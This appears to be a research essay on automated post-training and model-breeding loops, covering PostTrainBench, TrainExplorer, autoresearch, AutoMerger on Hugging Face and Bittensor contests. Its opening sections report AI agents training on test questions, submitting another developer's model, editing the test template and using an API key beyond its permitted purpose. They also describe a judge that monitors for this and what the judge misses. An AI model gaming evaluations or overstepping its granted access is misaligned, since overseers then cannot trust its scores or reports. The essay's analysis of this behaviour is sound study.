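Some of the agents in PostTrainBench trained models on the test questions. Such a model will usually outscore one that wasn't trained on them, so a loop that keeps the top scorer will usually select it.

Training on test data was the most common violation. Kimi K2.5 broke a different rule by submitting Alibaba's finished version of Qwen3-1.7B after its own attempts failed. GPT-5.1 Codex Max was given an API key only for running the test, but used it to have another model write training data. Hours earlier it had written that this was forbidden. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

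Some violations may have been mistakes. The function-calling dataset on the Hub has a part labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice this.

An automated judge, an agent running GPT-5.1 Codex, reads the code from each run. If it finds a violation, the run receives the untrained model's score. Rank and colleagues report 23 contamination flags across five agents that they added in a later round of testing. Opus 4.6 received 12 of these flags in its 84 runs, eight of them on HumanEval. Its average of 23.2% already includes the penalty for violations that the judge caught.

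Rank and colleagues see a correlation between capability and rule-breaking, since the best agent also broke the rules most often. Their results support this only weakly. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, at 21.6%, and was never flagged. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 scored only about 10%, and both broke the rules although they did a third as many runs as Opus 4.6. The results do show that an agent with a high score may still have broken the rules, and that a capable agent can break a rule it has read.

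#### What the judge may miss

The judge caught agents that trained directly on the test questions. It also caught less obvious cases, such as the use of a public dataset that happened to include problems derived from the test. Such cases are hard to find by reading code, because a dataset's name doesn't show everything in it. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can produce both false positives and false negatives, but they give no error rate.

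The judge's instructions also cover only the training data and the starting model, not API keys or the template that formats the test questions. According to the changelog on the PostTrainBench site, the organisers reran some jobs by five agents on 3 March 2026 because agents had edited that template. In one such case, Gemini 3 Pro reported the change in its final message.

People had already been repairing the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures whether agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, suggests that several of PostTrainBench's rules were patches added after early experiments. Rank and colleagues report that under a simpler prompt, one agent altered the testing software and another downloaded a finished model, so the researchers rewrote the prompt and added the judge. The agents worked unsupervised for ten hours at a time, but the scoring depended on people who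 noticed what had gone wrong and changed the rules.

Making violations impossible is safer than looking for them afterwards. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026), the training program accepts only the assigned base model, and the agent cannot alter the test scripts. The system also stores a digital fingerprint of every data source, so an auditor can later check exactly what a model was trained on. Keeping test questions out of the training data is harder, because an agent with web access can come across copies of them, and the system still relies partly on written rules.

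Even in a clean run, the agent may test its model on the benchmark as often as it likes and submit the version that scored best. Part of the final score can therefore be luck, as with the merged models that VIDRAFT picked, and a new user of the model would not benefit from that luck.

#### Was the 89% clean?

Rank and colleagues don't say whether the run that got Gemma 3 to 89% on function calling broke the rules, but it may have. The same agent did 12 function-calling runs under the ten-hour limit, and the researchers found violations with three of the four base models, without naming the three. The agent's average on this benchmark was only 30.8%, about what it would be if four runs had scored 90% and the other eight had been counted at the untrained models' score.

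If the 89% comes from the official scoring, it must have passed the judge, because a score that failed would have been replaced. That is decent evidence but not proof.

Later results make this one run less important. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, averages 94.4% on function calling across all four base models, compared with 85.0% for the developers' versions. The judge apparently disqualified none of the 12 runs, since a disqualified run counts at the untrained score and even one would have brought the average below 94.4%. Unless the judge missed something, agents can beat the developers on this narrow task.

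### Newer agents and better tools

The top score on PostTrainBench has risen quickly. Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, scored 9.9%. Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% in the March 2026 paper, and Opus 4.7 took first place on the leaderboard on 24 April. In more recent public results that *TrainExplorer* (2026) reproduces, GPT-5.6 Sol leads the general-purpose agents with 36.2%, followed by Opus 4.8 with 32.9% and Kimi K3 with 32.0%.

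Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page charts the same scores, but Epoch takes them from the public leaderboard, so its chart is not a second measurement.

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about two thirds of the gap between the untrained models and the developers' versions, compared with about a third for Opus 4.6. Its gains were also much broader. The models it trained beat few-shot prompting on all seven benchmarks, scoring 69% against 45% in school mathematics and 64% against 32% in programming. These results contradict the conclusion, reasonable in March, that agents mostly teach models function calling and formatting.

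Other researchers have tried to get more out of the same language models by giving them better tools. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, wrote down what experienced engineers do and built it into the agent's working environment. Their system has four parts:

- The data tools make the agent look at how the benchmark presents its questions before it builds a dataset, and then check the dataset for errors and leaked test questions.
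- The training tools fix one standard software package, so the agent can't waste hours writing its own or switching between several.
- The evaluation tools run the real benchmark, show the agent 15 random answers and make it say whether each kind of failure comes from the data, the training or the test format.
- The logging and planning tools record every attempt and require a stated goal for the next one.

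GPT-5.4 scored 26.9% with these tools and 23.2% with only a command line. A cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved more, from 12.1% to 19.6%. Yu and colleagues used H20 processors, which are slower than the H100, but the hardware was the same with and without the tools.

The gain for GPT-5.4 is not much larger than the difference between testers. The same model with only a command line scored 20.2% when Rank and colleagues ran it. Yu and colleagues also tested their system with one part removed at a time, using a single base model, and those results look noisy too. The complete system scored 32.6% and the plain command line 26.7%, but the system without its training tools scored only 20.2%. The remaining parts may depend on the training tools, or single runs may vary a lot. The improvement for DeepSeek is more convincing because it is twice as large.

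In Yu and colleagues' runs with the complete system, agents made 111 attempts in which they sent a trained model to be tested. Only seven led to an improvement that the agents kept, so they discarded nearly all the variants, as happens in most breeding.

#### Getting agents to try something different

TrainExplorer attacks the habit of refining the first idea. A planning agent starts by looking through a library of more than 300 research papers for methods that suit the task. Three other agents then work in a cycle:

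1. The Idea agent picks an earlier attempt as the parent and proposes one change to it.
2. The Builder agent writes the code, trains the model and tests it.
3. The Critic agent compares the new model with its parent, question by question, and records what the change did.

An agent may change only one component at a time. If it adds new data and changes the training method in the same attempt, and the score rises by 3 points, the result doesn't show which change helped. One might have raised the score by 5 points while the other lowered it by 2.

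This system comes closer to breeding than the others because it records each attempt's parents and can return to an older attempt. However, it breeds training recipes rather than models, and software picks the parents using a score that people defined.

TrainExplorer scored 39.0% with the language model GLM-5.2, while the ordinary Claude Code scaffold scored 31.7% with the same model. TrainExplorer changed its training objective or data source in 37.5% of consecutive training runs, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. With the smallest base model, its score fell from 37.8% to 32.5% without planning, and to 34.2% when several changes were allowed at once.

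| Benchmark (score in %) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | TrainExplorer | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 7.5 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 26.4 | 36.7 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| BFCL | 94.4 | 9.7 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| GPQA | 30.1 | 25.2 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | 69.5 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench | 27.4 | 31.8 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | 64.0 | 62.3 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 36.2 | 32.0 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

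TrainExplorer's lead of 2.8 points over GPT-5.6 Sol is less impressive than its result against GLM-5.2 alone. About a third of the lead comes from AIME, which has the largest weight of any benchmark but only 30 problems, so the difference there is roughly one extra problem solved per model. TrainExplorer also picks its final model by its benchmark score, then reports the average of three new runs on the same questions. This doesn't correct for the chance that the chosen model happened to suit those questions.

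The ranking also still depends heavily on the function-calling benchmark, where Kimi K3 scored 9.7%. If Kimi K3 had matched GPT-5.6 Sol there, its average would have been about 38%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and close to TrainExplorer. Nearly half of TrainExplorer's gain over plain GLM-5.2 comes from the same benchmark. Earlier agents had trained on this benchmark's test questions, so an outside audit of the training data would be most useful there.

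Agents can also redesign the training method. *Athanor* (2026) includes a log of an agent twelve hours into a reinforcement-learning project. An alert the agent had set on its training log notified it of new test results, which showed that the model's answers were being cut off at the length limit as often after 25 training steps as before. The model always chose its most likely next word in the test but picked words partly at random in training, so the agent rewrote the training program to make a quarter of the training attempts follow the test's rule. It also removed the larger logic puzzles from the data, stopped the old run after two hours and 40 minutes, and went on to train with the new program. Few agents in the March runs attempted reinforcement learning.

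### Autoresearch loops

A simpler loop became popular in 2026 through *autoresearch*, an open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The agent gets a working program that trains a small language model from random weights on a single processor. It may edit only one file, which is about 630 lines long according to *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026). Each experiment has a fixed amount of time. The score is the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text.

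*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) prints instructions for an agent in this style. The agent thinks of a change, edits the file, saves a version, runs the experiment and logs the result. It keeps the change if the score improved and restores the previous version if the score got worse or the program crashed. The instructions require it to repeat these steps without stopping.

Suppose the original program reaches a loss of 1.000. A new learning rate lowers it to 0.990, so the agent keeps it. A wider network then gives 0.995, so the agent undoes that change. The wider network might have reached 0.970 after two more adjustments, but the agent never tries them because it discards any change that doesn't lower the loss immediately. M2N2 keeps an archive of different models partly to avoid such dead ends, whereas an autoresearch loop keeps only one version of the program and compares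 each new version only with that one.

Child models inherit code but not weights, because every experiment trains a new model from scratch. Hendrycks would still count this as inheritance, and small improvements can add up overnight. Karpathy reported that agents found better network designs and settings over hundreds of unattended experiments. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), a version with several specialised agents improved all three programs it started from. One had to train a language model under a strict size limit, another had a fixed training budget, and the third had to train an image classifier as fast as possible while meeting a set accuracy.

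These loops can run short of variety. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) studies what it calls mode collapse in autoresearch, where an agent ends up making the same few kinds of edit. In the first 60 or so experiments of one run, the agent changed an optimiser setting, replaced a network component and gave the model longer texts to read, but its later edits were less varied. An agent proposes changes it already considers promising, so running it longer doesn't guarantee new ideas, much as breeding from the same few merged models stops producing anything new. TrainExplorer's library of papers is one remedy, although the ideas in it still come mostly from people.

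*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* raises a more basic worry about an agent making hundreds of decisions in a row, unsupervised, based on an imperfect score. If changes can raise the score without improving the model, an agent that keeps every higher-scoring change will accumulate them.

It is also hard to tell how much of the success is due to the agent. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) points out that purpose-built research systems impose fixed cycles, roles and records, which makes it hard to separate their results from the ability of the underlying language model. The same applies to AutoTrainess and TrainExplorer. Software now chooses the individual experiments in these systems, following a procedure that people chose.

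## Observed practice: automated merging and publishing on Hugging Face

Loops on the Hub are messier than those in experiments because the models are public. Strangers can build on them, test them or enter them in a ranking, and the loop's owner may never know. AutoMerger, a program that Maxime Labonne ran on Hugging Face's servers in the spring of 2024, is a good case to study because its source code is public, so anyone can check which choices were automated and which Labonne made himself.

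### What AutoMerger did

In its last version, the program repeats six steps:

1. Download the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking. Keep the models that have eight billion weights and Meta's Llama design, sort them by their score on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge), and take the top 15.
2. Draw two of the 15 at random.
3. Draw a merging method. The odds are 60% for DARE with TIES, 30% for SLERP and 10% for model stock, which averages the parents and pulls the result towards their base model.
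4. Merge the two models, write a model card (the description that accompanies a model on the Hub) and upload everything.
5. Rent a graphics processor to test the new model on four benchmarks, with the scores going to a second ranking, Labonne's Yet Another LLM Leaderboard.
6. Wait three hours and start again.

Nobody approves a model at any point. The program starts each round three hours after the previous one ends, so it makes slightly fewer than eight models a day.

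Only the draws in steps 2 and 3 vary. The mixing coefficients are fixed, and those for SLERP are the ones Labonne had used for Marcoro14. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and the order of the parents matters for two of the three methods, so a given list allows 210 + 210 + 105 = 525 recipes. CMA-ES would use the early scores to choose the next recipes, whereas AutoMerger keeps drawing at random.

The program publishes each model before testing it. If a merge fails, the code prints an error message and still uploads whatever is in the folder. That could be a card with no model. It could also be the previous model under a new name, because the clean-up routine skips subfolders and the merged weights are in one. The Hub user nlpguy reported the missing models early on in *autogenerated merges are all empty*, and Labonne replied that the program was still a work in progress. He didn't give the cause,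 but this part of the code would produce that result.

### Who made the seven choices

| Choice | Made by | How |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Labonne | He decided to cross leading models of one size |
| Variants | Code | It draws the parents and method, using odds and coefficients that Labonne fixed |
| Scoring | Labonne | He picked the four benchmarks, and code runs them |
| Keeping | Labonne | He wrote the rule that only the top 15 on the Open LLM Leaderboard can be parents |
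| Publication | Code | It uploads every merge and sets the licence by a rule |
| Adoption | Code and people | Code picks parents for AutoMerger's next merges, and people decide on any other use |
| Payment | Labonne and Hugging Face | His account rents the processor, and Hugging Face granted him free resources |

The program uses a crude rule to choose the child's licence. If one parent has the permissive Apache licence, the child gets it too, unless the other parent has one particular non-commercial licence. The program ignores any other conditions in the second parent's licence.

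Labonne's rule for keeping models is what breeders call truncation selection. All 15 models on the list have the same chance of becoming parents, and lower-ranked models have none. Each listed model has a 2 in 15 chance of being in the next pair, so it can expect about one child a day while it stays on the list. An earlier version took the top 20 in the leaderboard's own order, and Labonne later switched to sorting by MMLU. This is still artificial selection, because Labonne changed which models the program bred from by editing a line or two of code.

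### How its offspring became parents

The scores from step 5 have no effect on step 1. AutoMerger takes parents from one leaderboard and posts its offspring's scores on another, so an offspring could become a parent only if it also got onto the first. Two versions of the code survive from after Labonne switched to Llama 3 models, and neither submits models to the first leaderboard. Hugging Face's *How to submit models on the Open LLM Leaderboard*, which covers a later edition of that leaderboard, describes a form where the submitter names a model and chooses its numerical precision.

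Models made by AutoMerger soon became parents of further merges. Labonne's card for *YamShadow-7B* lists it as an automated merge of two other users' models, yam-jom-7B and shadow-clown-7B-slerp, and Featherless' *YamShadow-7B* (2024) gives its publication date as 10 March 2024. Five days later, AutoMerger published two models with YamShadow as a parent, according to Featherless' *Experiment26Yamshadow-7B* (2024) and *Inex12Yamshadow-7B* (2024). It published a third on 20 March, according to *Strangemerges_32Yamshadow-7B* (2024). In those five days, somebody had entered YamShadow on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face had tested it, and it had ranked high enough for AutoMerger to draw it as a parent.

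The spelling of the names suggests that AutoMerger made these crosses, rather than Labonne by hand. The program takes the first part of each parent's name, lowercases all but the first letter, and joins the parts, which turns "YamShadow" into "Yamshadow".

Featherless' *ShadowYamshadow-7B* describes another cross, which shows how inbred such a population can get. The parents are YamShadow and shadow-clown, which was itself a parent of YamShadow. YamShadow's recipe placed that model about 60% of the way from yam-jom to shadow-clown. The new cross's SLERP settings average out to an even split, so the resulting model is about 80% shadow-clown (half of 100% plus half of 60%). M2N2 avoids such matches by choosing partners with different strengths, but AutoMerger has no rule against them.

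#### Who entered YamShadow?

Nobody can tell from the Open LLM Leaderboard who submitted a model. In *Request for Enhanced Model Submission Tracking on HuggingFaceH4/open_llm_leaderboard*, a Hugging Face staff member explains that the company doesn't store who submits which model, and that submitters don't need an account.

People could also submit models they didn't own. In the thread *Queue is currently very slow*, opened by the user Walmart-the-bag, one model maker complained that somebody had submitted 11 of his models within seven days. Those submissions counted toward his weekly limit, so he had to wait to submit the one he wanted tested. Staff replied that they let people submit each other's models because some makers are less keen on an accurate evaluation, and that people had found ways around the weekly limit.

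So Labonne, a stranger or somebody's script may have entered YamShadow, and the family trees would look the same whether a person or a script did it. If a person picked it out of AutoMerger's many merges, that person's judgement decided which merges could breed. If a script entered every merge it found, the selection depended entirely on the ranking and Labonne's cut-off.

### Was the best merge a better model?

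The most successful model merged from YamShadow was YamshadowExperiment28-7B, which combined it with a model by another user, Yam Peleg, using SLERP. Labonne reported in *AutoMerger created the best 7B model on the Open LLM Leaderboard* that the merged model had led its size class for a week. AutoMerger had made 156 models by then, which would have taken almost three weeks at full speed.

Labonne didn't think the model was unusually good. It seemed no smarter to him than an earlier merge, AlphaMonarch, and he found several mathematics and reasoning problems that it failed. On his own leaderboard it ranked only ninth among the automated merges, although the scores were very close. Labonne (2024), in *YamshadowExperiment28-7B*, warned users that its first place was probably a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model was better suited to the questions on the leaderboard it topped than to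 other work.

However, on EQ-Bench, a separate test that Samuel Paech ran, the model beat all of Labonne's earlier ones and some much larger models from companies. Overfitting is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, but Labonne's explanation still seems right for most of the lead. With 156 attempts, at least one merge was likely to score well by chance. The model's parents also came from the top of the same leaderboard, and Labonne had suspected that choosing parents this way contaminated Marcoro14.

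In *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, another user, kosti, analyzed 110 of the merges, 61 made with SLERP and 49 with DARE-TIES. The DARE-TIES group had slightly more poor models, and the SLERP group had somewhat more good ones, though not consistently. Models with higher scores on two of the other benchmarks tended to have lower scores on TruthfulQA, so breeding for one of these tests could well lower scores on another.

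kosti doesn't mention that the data contain more SLERP merges than expected. The program's odds at the time were 40% for SLERP and 60% for DARE-TIES, so about 44 of the 110 merges should have used SLERP, but 61 did. That would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Either the odds had been different for a while, or DARE-TIES merges were more likely to go missing before they reached the leaderboard. If the missing merges had failed, kosti's comparison makes DARE-TIES look better than it was. The most frequently used parent appeared 14 times. If the count includes both parents of each merge, that is unremarkable, because a model that stayed on a list of 20 throughout would be expected to appear about 11 times.

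### Keeping it running

AutoMerger needed a good deal of human help. Under his username mlabonne, Labonne filed two requests titled *Apply for community grant*. He asked first for a stronger processor with enough memory to merge models, then for 15 gigabytes of permanent storage, about the size of one merged model. Hugging Face staff granted both. He also had to keep money in the account that rented the test processors. If ten attempts to rent one fail in a row, the program stops until somebody restarts it.

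The file history in mlabonne's *AutoMerger* shows 70 saved changes, some of which kept the program up to date with changes to the leaderboard. One version excludes models that the leaderboard had flagged. The last version, read literally, accepts only flagged models, but Hugging Face had most likely reversed the meaning of the column that marks them.

The version that excludes flagged models also did not use the two parents it picked at random. After Meta released Llama 3, Labonne replaced all three recipes with one that always merged the same three models, presumably to test the new set-up. The program still named each merge after the random pair. LlamaBarcenas-7B got its name this way, although the recipe on its Hugging Face page contains no model called Barcenas.

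AutoMerger ran for a few months. It was paused by about July 2024, according to the *automerger* profile page on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face still listed it as paused in late 2025.

One program of this kind proves that software can merge models, publish them and breed from the results for weeks without a person approving any model. It is not evidence of how common such programs are. It is also poor evidence on whether breeding improves models, because nobody ran a comparison with parents from the bottom of the list or from a different leaderboard. The documented lineage includes only two automated generations, and a person may have connected them by filling in a form.

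### Asking a chatbot for the recipe

In *I had a similar idea recently*, a post on AutoMerger's discussion page, the user CultriX described a loop that replaces the random draw with a language model. CultriX exported the top 20 models from a leaderboard with their scores and merge recipes, gave the list to ChatGPT, and told it to write a recipe that would beat them all. CultriX then pasted the recipe into one notebook to build the model and another to test it, and repeated the process several times a day with the new results added. One of the resulting models, MergeCeption-7B-v3, topped CultriX's own leaderboard.

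In this version a person moved every recipe from one program to the next. CultriX suggested a scheduled job that would do this automatically five times a day, but didn't report running one. Someone replied that the best 7B model could write the recipes instead of ChatGPT. The bred models would then choose the next parents, although the final selection would still depend on a person's benchmark.

### Hugging Face Skills

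Agents that train models can also publish them. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (4 December 2025) introduced Hugging Face Skills, packages of instructions and scripts that coding agents use for particular jobs. The training skill works with Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

In the main example, a person asks the agent to fine-tune Qwen3-0.6B on a named set of programming problems. The agent checks the data format, picks a processor and prepares the training script. It then shows the person the settings, the new model's name and the estimated cost (30 cents for 20 minutes), and asks whether to submit the job. Once the person approves, the training runs on Hugging Face's machines, and the finished model goes straight to the person's Hub account. For a model of three to seven billion weights, the guide suggests a budget of $15 to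 $40.

Hugging Face calls this "the full loop", but it isn't a breeding loop. The person supplies the goal, the parent model, the data, the money and an access token that lets the agent write to the account. The example includes no benchmark test before publication and no comparison with an earlier model. The agent produces a second generation only if the person asks for one, for instance by telling it to train the new model further on preference data.

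Users can turn off the approval step. The same guide includes a command that starts Codex without it, although only to check that the installation worked.

### ml-intern

Hugging Face's newer agent, *ML Intern*, can run without human approval. Its documentation describes two modes. In interactive mode, the person chats with the agent, which asks before it does anything risky. In headless mode, the person types one prompt, such as a request to fine-tune Llama on their dataset, and the program automatically approves every action. Kumari was testing the tool by May 2026 (*ML Intern in Practice*, 2026).

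KDnuggets' *Getting Started with Hugging Face ML Intern* describes the agent's work as a cycle of research, data preparation, coding, training, evaluation and publishing. By default, the agent can take up to 300 turns, and it detects when it keeps repeating the same action. The guide suggests headless mode for scheduled nightly experiments. It also recommends adding "do not push to Hub" to the prompt if the model should stay private, so users may need to turn publishing off themselves.

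Users still supply an account, access tokens, a prompt and money. They can lower the limit on turns, but this only loosely limits spending, because a single turn can launch a long training job. KDnuggets says users should also read the training logs and check the evaluation themselves, but headless mode doesn't require them to do so before the model goes online.

Hugging Face has reported that the agent raised a small Qwen model's score on GPQA from about 10% to 32% in under ten hours. The model started below random guessing, so much of the gain may come from learning the answer format, as in PostTrainBench.

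A nightly ml-intern job could in principle start from the best model of the night before, which would make it AutoMerger with training added. KDnuggets doesn't describe anyone doing this. The user would have to include a rule for picking the parent model in the prompt or leave the choice to the agent.

### PocketFactory

PocketFactory is a smaller tool, and much less is known about it. PocketWeights' *AutoMerge-6e703cda* describes a model that PocketFactory generated by merging Qwen2.5-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the version that Alibaba fine-tuned to follow instructions. The model comes in three compressed formats for ordinary computers, and the model card includes a request for satisfied users to donate towards the cost of computing.

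One parent is a fine-tune of the other, as seems true of Darwin-27B-Opus's parents, so a weighted average would simply dilute the instruction training. The card gives no merging method, coefficients or test scores, so users have no stated reason to prefer the child to the Instruct parent. It also doesn't explain how PocketFactory picks parents. The name looks machine-made, but a person may well have chosen the two Qwen models.

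| Step | Hugging Face Skills | ml-intern, headless | PocketFactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Person | Person, in one prompt | Not documented |
| Pick the parent model | Person | Person or agent | Not documented |
| Approve the job | Person, by default | Nobody | Not documented |
| Test the result | Only if the person asks | Agent | No scores on the card |
| Publish | Software, after approval of the job | Agent, unless told not to | Probably software |
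| Pay | Person | Person | Account owner, who asks for donations |

### Why automated uploads are hard to count

The announcement of Skills and the guides to ml-intern include no figure for how many models on the Hub come from bots or agents. AutoMerger's 156 models are a tiny fraction of the more than 2.6 million models Wu and colleagues counted, but many people could be running something similar.

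Counting uploads from accounts that look like bots would be a poor measure of automation, because it can include models that people specified and miss models that agents made. An account called MergeKitBot uploaded mergekit-community's *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq*, according to the model page. But a person may have specified that merge, since mergekit has a web form where, as Arcee AI's *How to Merge Llama3 Using MergeKit* explains, a person pastes in a recipe, names the model and clicks a button. Skills and ml-intern upload under the user's own name, so an agent could pick the data, train the model and publish it, and the Hub would list it as an ordinary member's upload.

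Accounts can also mix automated and human activity. Hugging Face's activity log for *automerger* shows that Labonne proposed edits to the cards of six of the bot's models, and that another user edited the card of a seventh.

The cards are no more reliable. Every AutoMerger card names Labonne as the creator, though he probably never saw most of the models before they went online. Featherless' catalogue is more misleading. It describes the settings of ShadowYamshadow-7B as "a fine-tuned approach to weight blending", but AutoMerger used the same values for every SLERP merge. AutoMerger tags its models with its own name, which helps identify them, but a text search for that name would also find other users' merges, such as allknowingroger's *YamMaths-7B-slerp*, whose tags include the name of its AutoMerger parent.

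Labels depend on what uploaders choose to declare. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, a user complains about unlabelled merges, and staff reply that they had asked people to tag merges and would flag any that users reported. If people omit something as basic as whether a model is a merge, a voluntary label for agent-made models would probably have gaps too. Even a complete list of repositories would miss some automated work, because Hugging Face's *Commit History* for the mergekit form includes a routine that periodically deletes empty models.

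Better records are possible. By default, ml-intern can save each session to a private dataset on the user's account, and users can make these logs public. Public logs would give a minimum count and show which decisions the agent made. Hugging Face could also record which program performed each upload. This would distinguish uploads made through a web form from those made by an agent, but it wouldn't show whether a person had looked at the model or had only written a prompt weeks earlier and left the schedule running.

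## Observed practice: software that adopts, pays for and copies models

A model on the Hub has descendants only if somebody builds on it and somebody pays for the computing. AutoMerger did much of the building, but Labonne and Hugging Face paid for the computing. On Bittensor, a network with its own cryptocurrency, programs score published models and pay the makers of the best ones. Many of those makers then train their next entry starting from whichever model is winning.

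### How the competitions score models

Bittensor is divided into more than a hundred markets called subnets, most of which are unrelated to breeding models. According to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*, a subnet's owner pays a fee to register it and sets its rules. Participants called miners do the work the owner asks for, and validators run the programs that grade it. The network pays both in TAO, a token it creates.

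*LLM pretraining* (Macrocosmos, Taoverse and colleagues, 2024) describes Subnet 9, where miners began competing to train language models in November 2023. A miner uploads a model to the Hub and records its location and hash, a short fingerprint of the file, on Bittensor's public ledger. Validators download the model and measure its perplexity on random batches of web text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is about the same as in a choice between ten equally likely ones. The batches have to be random because miners can read the validators' code and would otherwise memorise the test.

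The rule favours earlier entries. On each batch, the older of two models wins if

(1 − ε) · L_old < L_new

where L is perplexity and ε was 0.005 in August 2024. If the older model scores 10.00, it counts as 9.95, so a newer model that scores 9.97 loses even though it is slightly better.

A model's win rate, R, is the share of comparisons it wins against all rivals on all batches. Its reward is proportional to e^(R/0.01), so a model with a win rate of 0.60 gets about 20 times as much as one with 0.57. In practice, the best model received more than 95% of the miners' reward.

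By August 2024, miners had earned about $5 million, and the competition had mostly produced a model that was good at predicting the text it was scored on. Their best model of about seven billion weights beat Falcon-7B, a state-backed model, on FineWeb Edu, the text collection used for scoring, with a perplexity of 8.6 against 9.9. Macrocosmos and colleagues conclude that the subnet's models matched Falcon on every test, but by their own figures the winner did worse than Falcon on the other two text collections, with 7.1 against 6.6 and 13.6 against 11.1.

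### Copies, hoarding and sterile winners

Because every entry is public, a miner could download the winner, change a few weights and submit it as new. The hash shows who uploaded a file first, but changing one weight produces a completely different hash, so it can't prevent this kind of copying. The 0.5% margin makes it unprofitable, since a near-copy won't beat the original by that much.

Subnet 97 also checks for copies directly. According to unarbos, in *Distil*, its miners make small models that imitate a large one, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The score is the KL divergence:

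KL = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability that the large model gives to a possible next token x, and Q(x) is the small model's probability. The KL divergence is 0 when the two models give identical probabilities. If the large model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the small model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.09.

A challenger replaces the reigning winner, or "king", only if its score is more than 1% lower. The king receives the whole reward. Distil's *How It Works* lists a king at 0.0688, so the next winner had to score below 0.0681. Validators also reject a model if its scores across two prompts follow almost exactly the same pattern as an earlier entry's, even if the hashes differ. Starting from the king may therefore be risky, because a lightly trained child could look like a copy. The rules include nothing about using winners as parents.

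Subnet 9's designers wanted winners to become parents, so that a newcomer could start from the best model instead of from random weights. They called this "rebasing". But miners earned money by staying on top, and their most dangerous competition came from models descended from their own, so they had a reason to make their models hard to train further. Macrocosmos and colleagues know of two ways to do this while keeping the model's answers normal. One is to shrink certain weights so far that training hardly changes them, while a later step in the network restores the scale of the output. The other is to enlarge weights attached to rarely active neurons, which has little effect in use but ruins the network once somebody trains it.

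Miners could also hoard models. The most profitable strategy was to publish a model just good enough to win and keep better ones in reserve until a rival caught up. Macrocosmos tried a smaller margin of 0.1% and planned one that shrinks over time, but it eventually dropped the winner-takes-all design. Macrocosmos' *Subnet 9 IOTA* attributes the hoarding to that design, and its *Why IOTA is different* criticizes the old contest for discarding all the work that wasn't in the best miner's model. In the new system, IOTA, miners train parts of one shared model, so there are no longer rival models to breed from.

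### 203 winners in seventy days

Subnet 3 moved in the opposite direction, from collaboration to competition. Under its former operator, Covenant AI, about twenty participants jointly trained a model with 72 billion weights (Clark, 2026, *ImportAI 449*). Covenant then left. Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves, known as Const, rebuilt the subnet in four days as a winner-takes-all contest called Teutonic, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer*.

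dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* gives the results of a contest that ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026. Miners trained challengers from the reigning model, using any data and method they liked. Validators tested both models on the same passages and recorded how much lower the challenger's loss was on each one. They then used a bootstrap, which means redrawing the passages at random, with repeats, and averaging the differences each time. They did this 10,000 times. The challenger won only if roughly the tenth-lowest of those averages was still above 0.0015.

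A challenger exactly as good as the king would pass this test less than once in a thousand attempts, so chance could explain only about two of the 203 wins in the contest's 2,163 duels. Teutonic therefore guarded against lucky winners far better than VIDRAFT did, although its scores still depended on which text the organisers chose.

A new winner took over about every eight hours. If each winner descended from the one before, the contest produced about 200 generations in ten weeks, far faster than the hand-picked line from Marcoro14. At that pace, a thousand generations would take about a year, though the contest's selection isn't the blind kind that worries Boudry.

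People also chose which winner to publish as the final model. They picked number 191, which won on 1 August, although twelve later challengers each beat the winner before them. dendriteholdings calls number 191 the best checkpoint but does not say by what measure. The organisers had adjusted the mix of test text during the contest, so the later winners may have met a different standard.

The published model averaged 62.3% on eleven benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant's much larger model. Nobody had independently reproduced these scores when dendriteholdings reported them, and the model's page doesn't identify the datasets or describe any check for leaked test questions. The page has shown 181 downloads in a month, so the many rounds of selection that produced the model evidently did little to get it adopted outside the contest.

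### Programs that train from the reigning model

Affine (Subnet 120) shows in more detail how miners choose parents. A challenger writes out its reasoning about a task, and a separate "teacher" model reads it. The main part of the challenger's score is how much this reasoning raises the probability that the teacher assigns to its own earlier answer. If the probability rises from 20% to 30%, the gain is ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41.

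*Affine SN120 mining harness* is one participant's toolkit from August 2026. A single command downloads the latest contest data, finds the model that is winning at that moment, trains it further, and tests and ranks the resulting variants. The parent model is therefore selected automatically. A person then decides whether to submit the top variant. That decision needs care, because each registered key allows only one submission ever and only 4 of the first 271 submissions had won.

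The toolkit also does much of its selecting before any model reaches a validator. A quick test costs $5 to $8 per variant, and a full rehearsal of the duel costs about $33. Checked against 79 past duels, the quick test would have rejected 92% of the entries and kept both winners. More training did not always help, as one operator's model won after 300 training steps but never won in its 1,500-step version.

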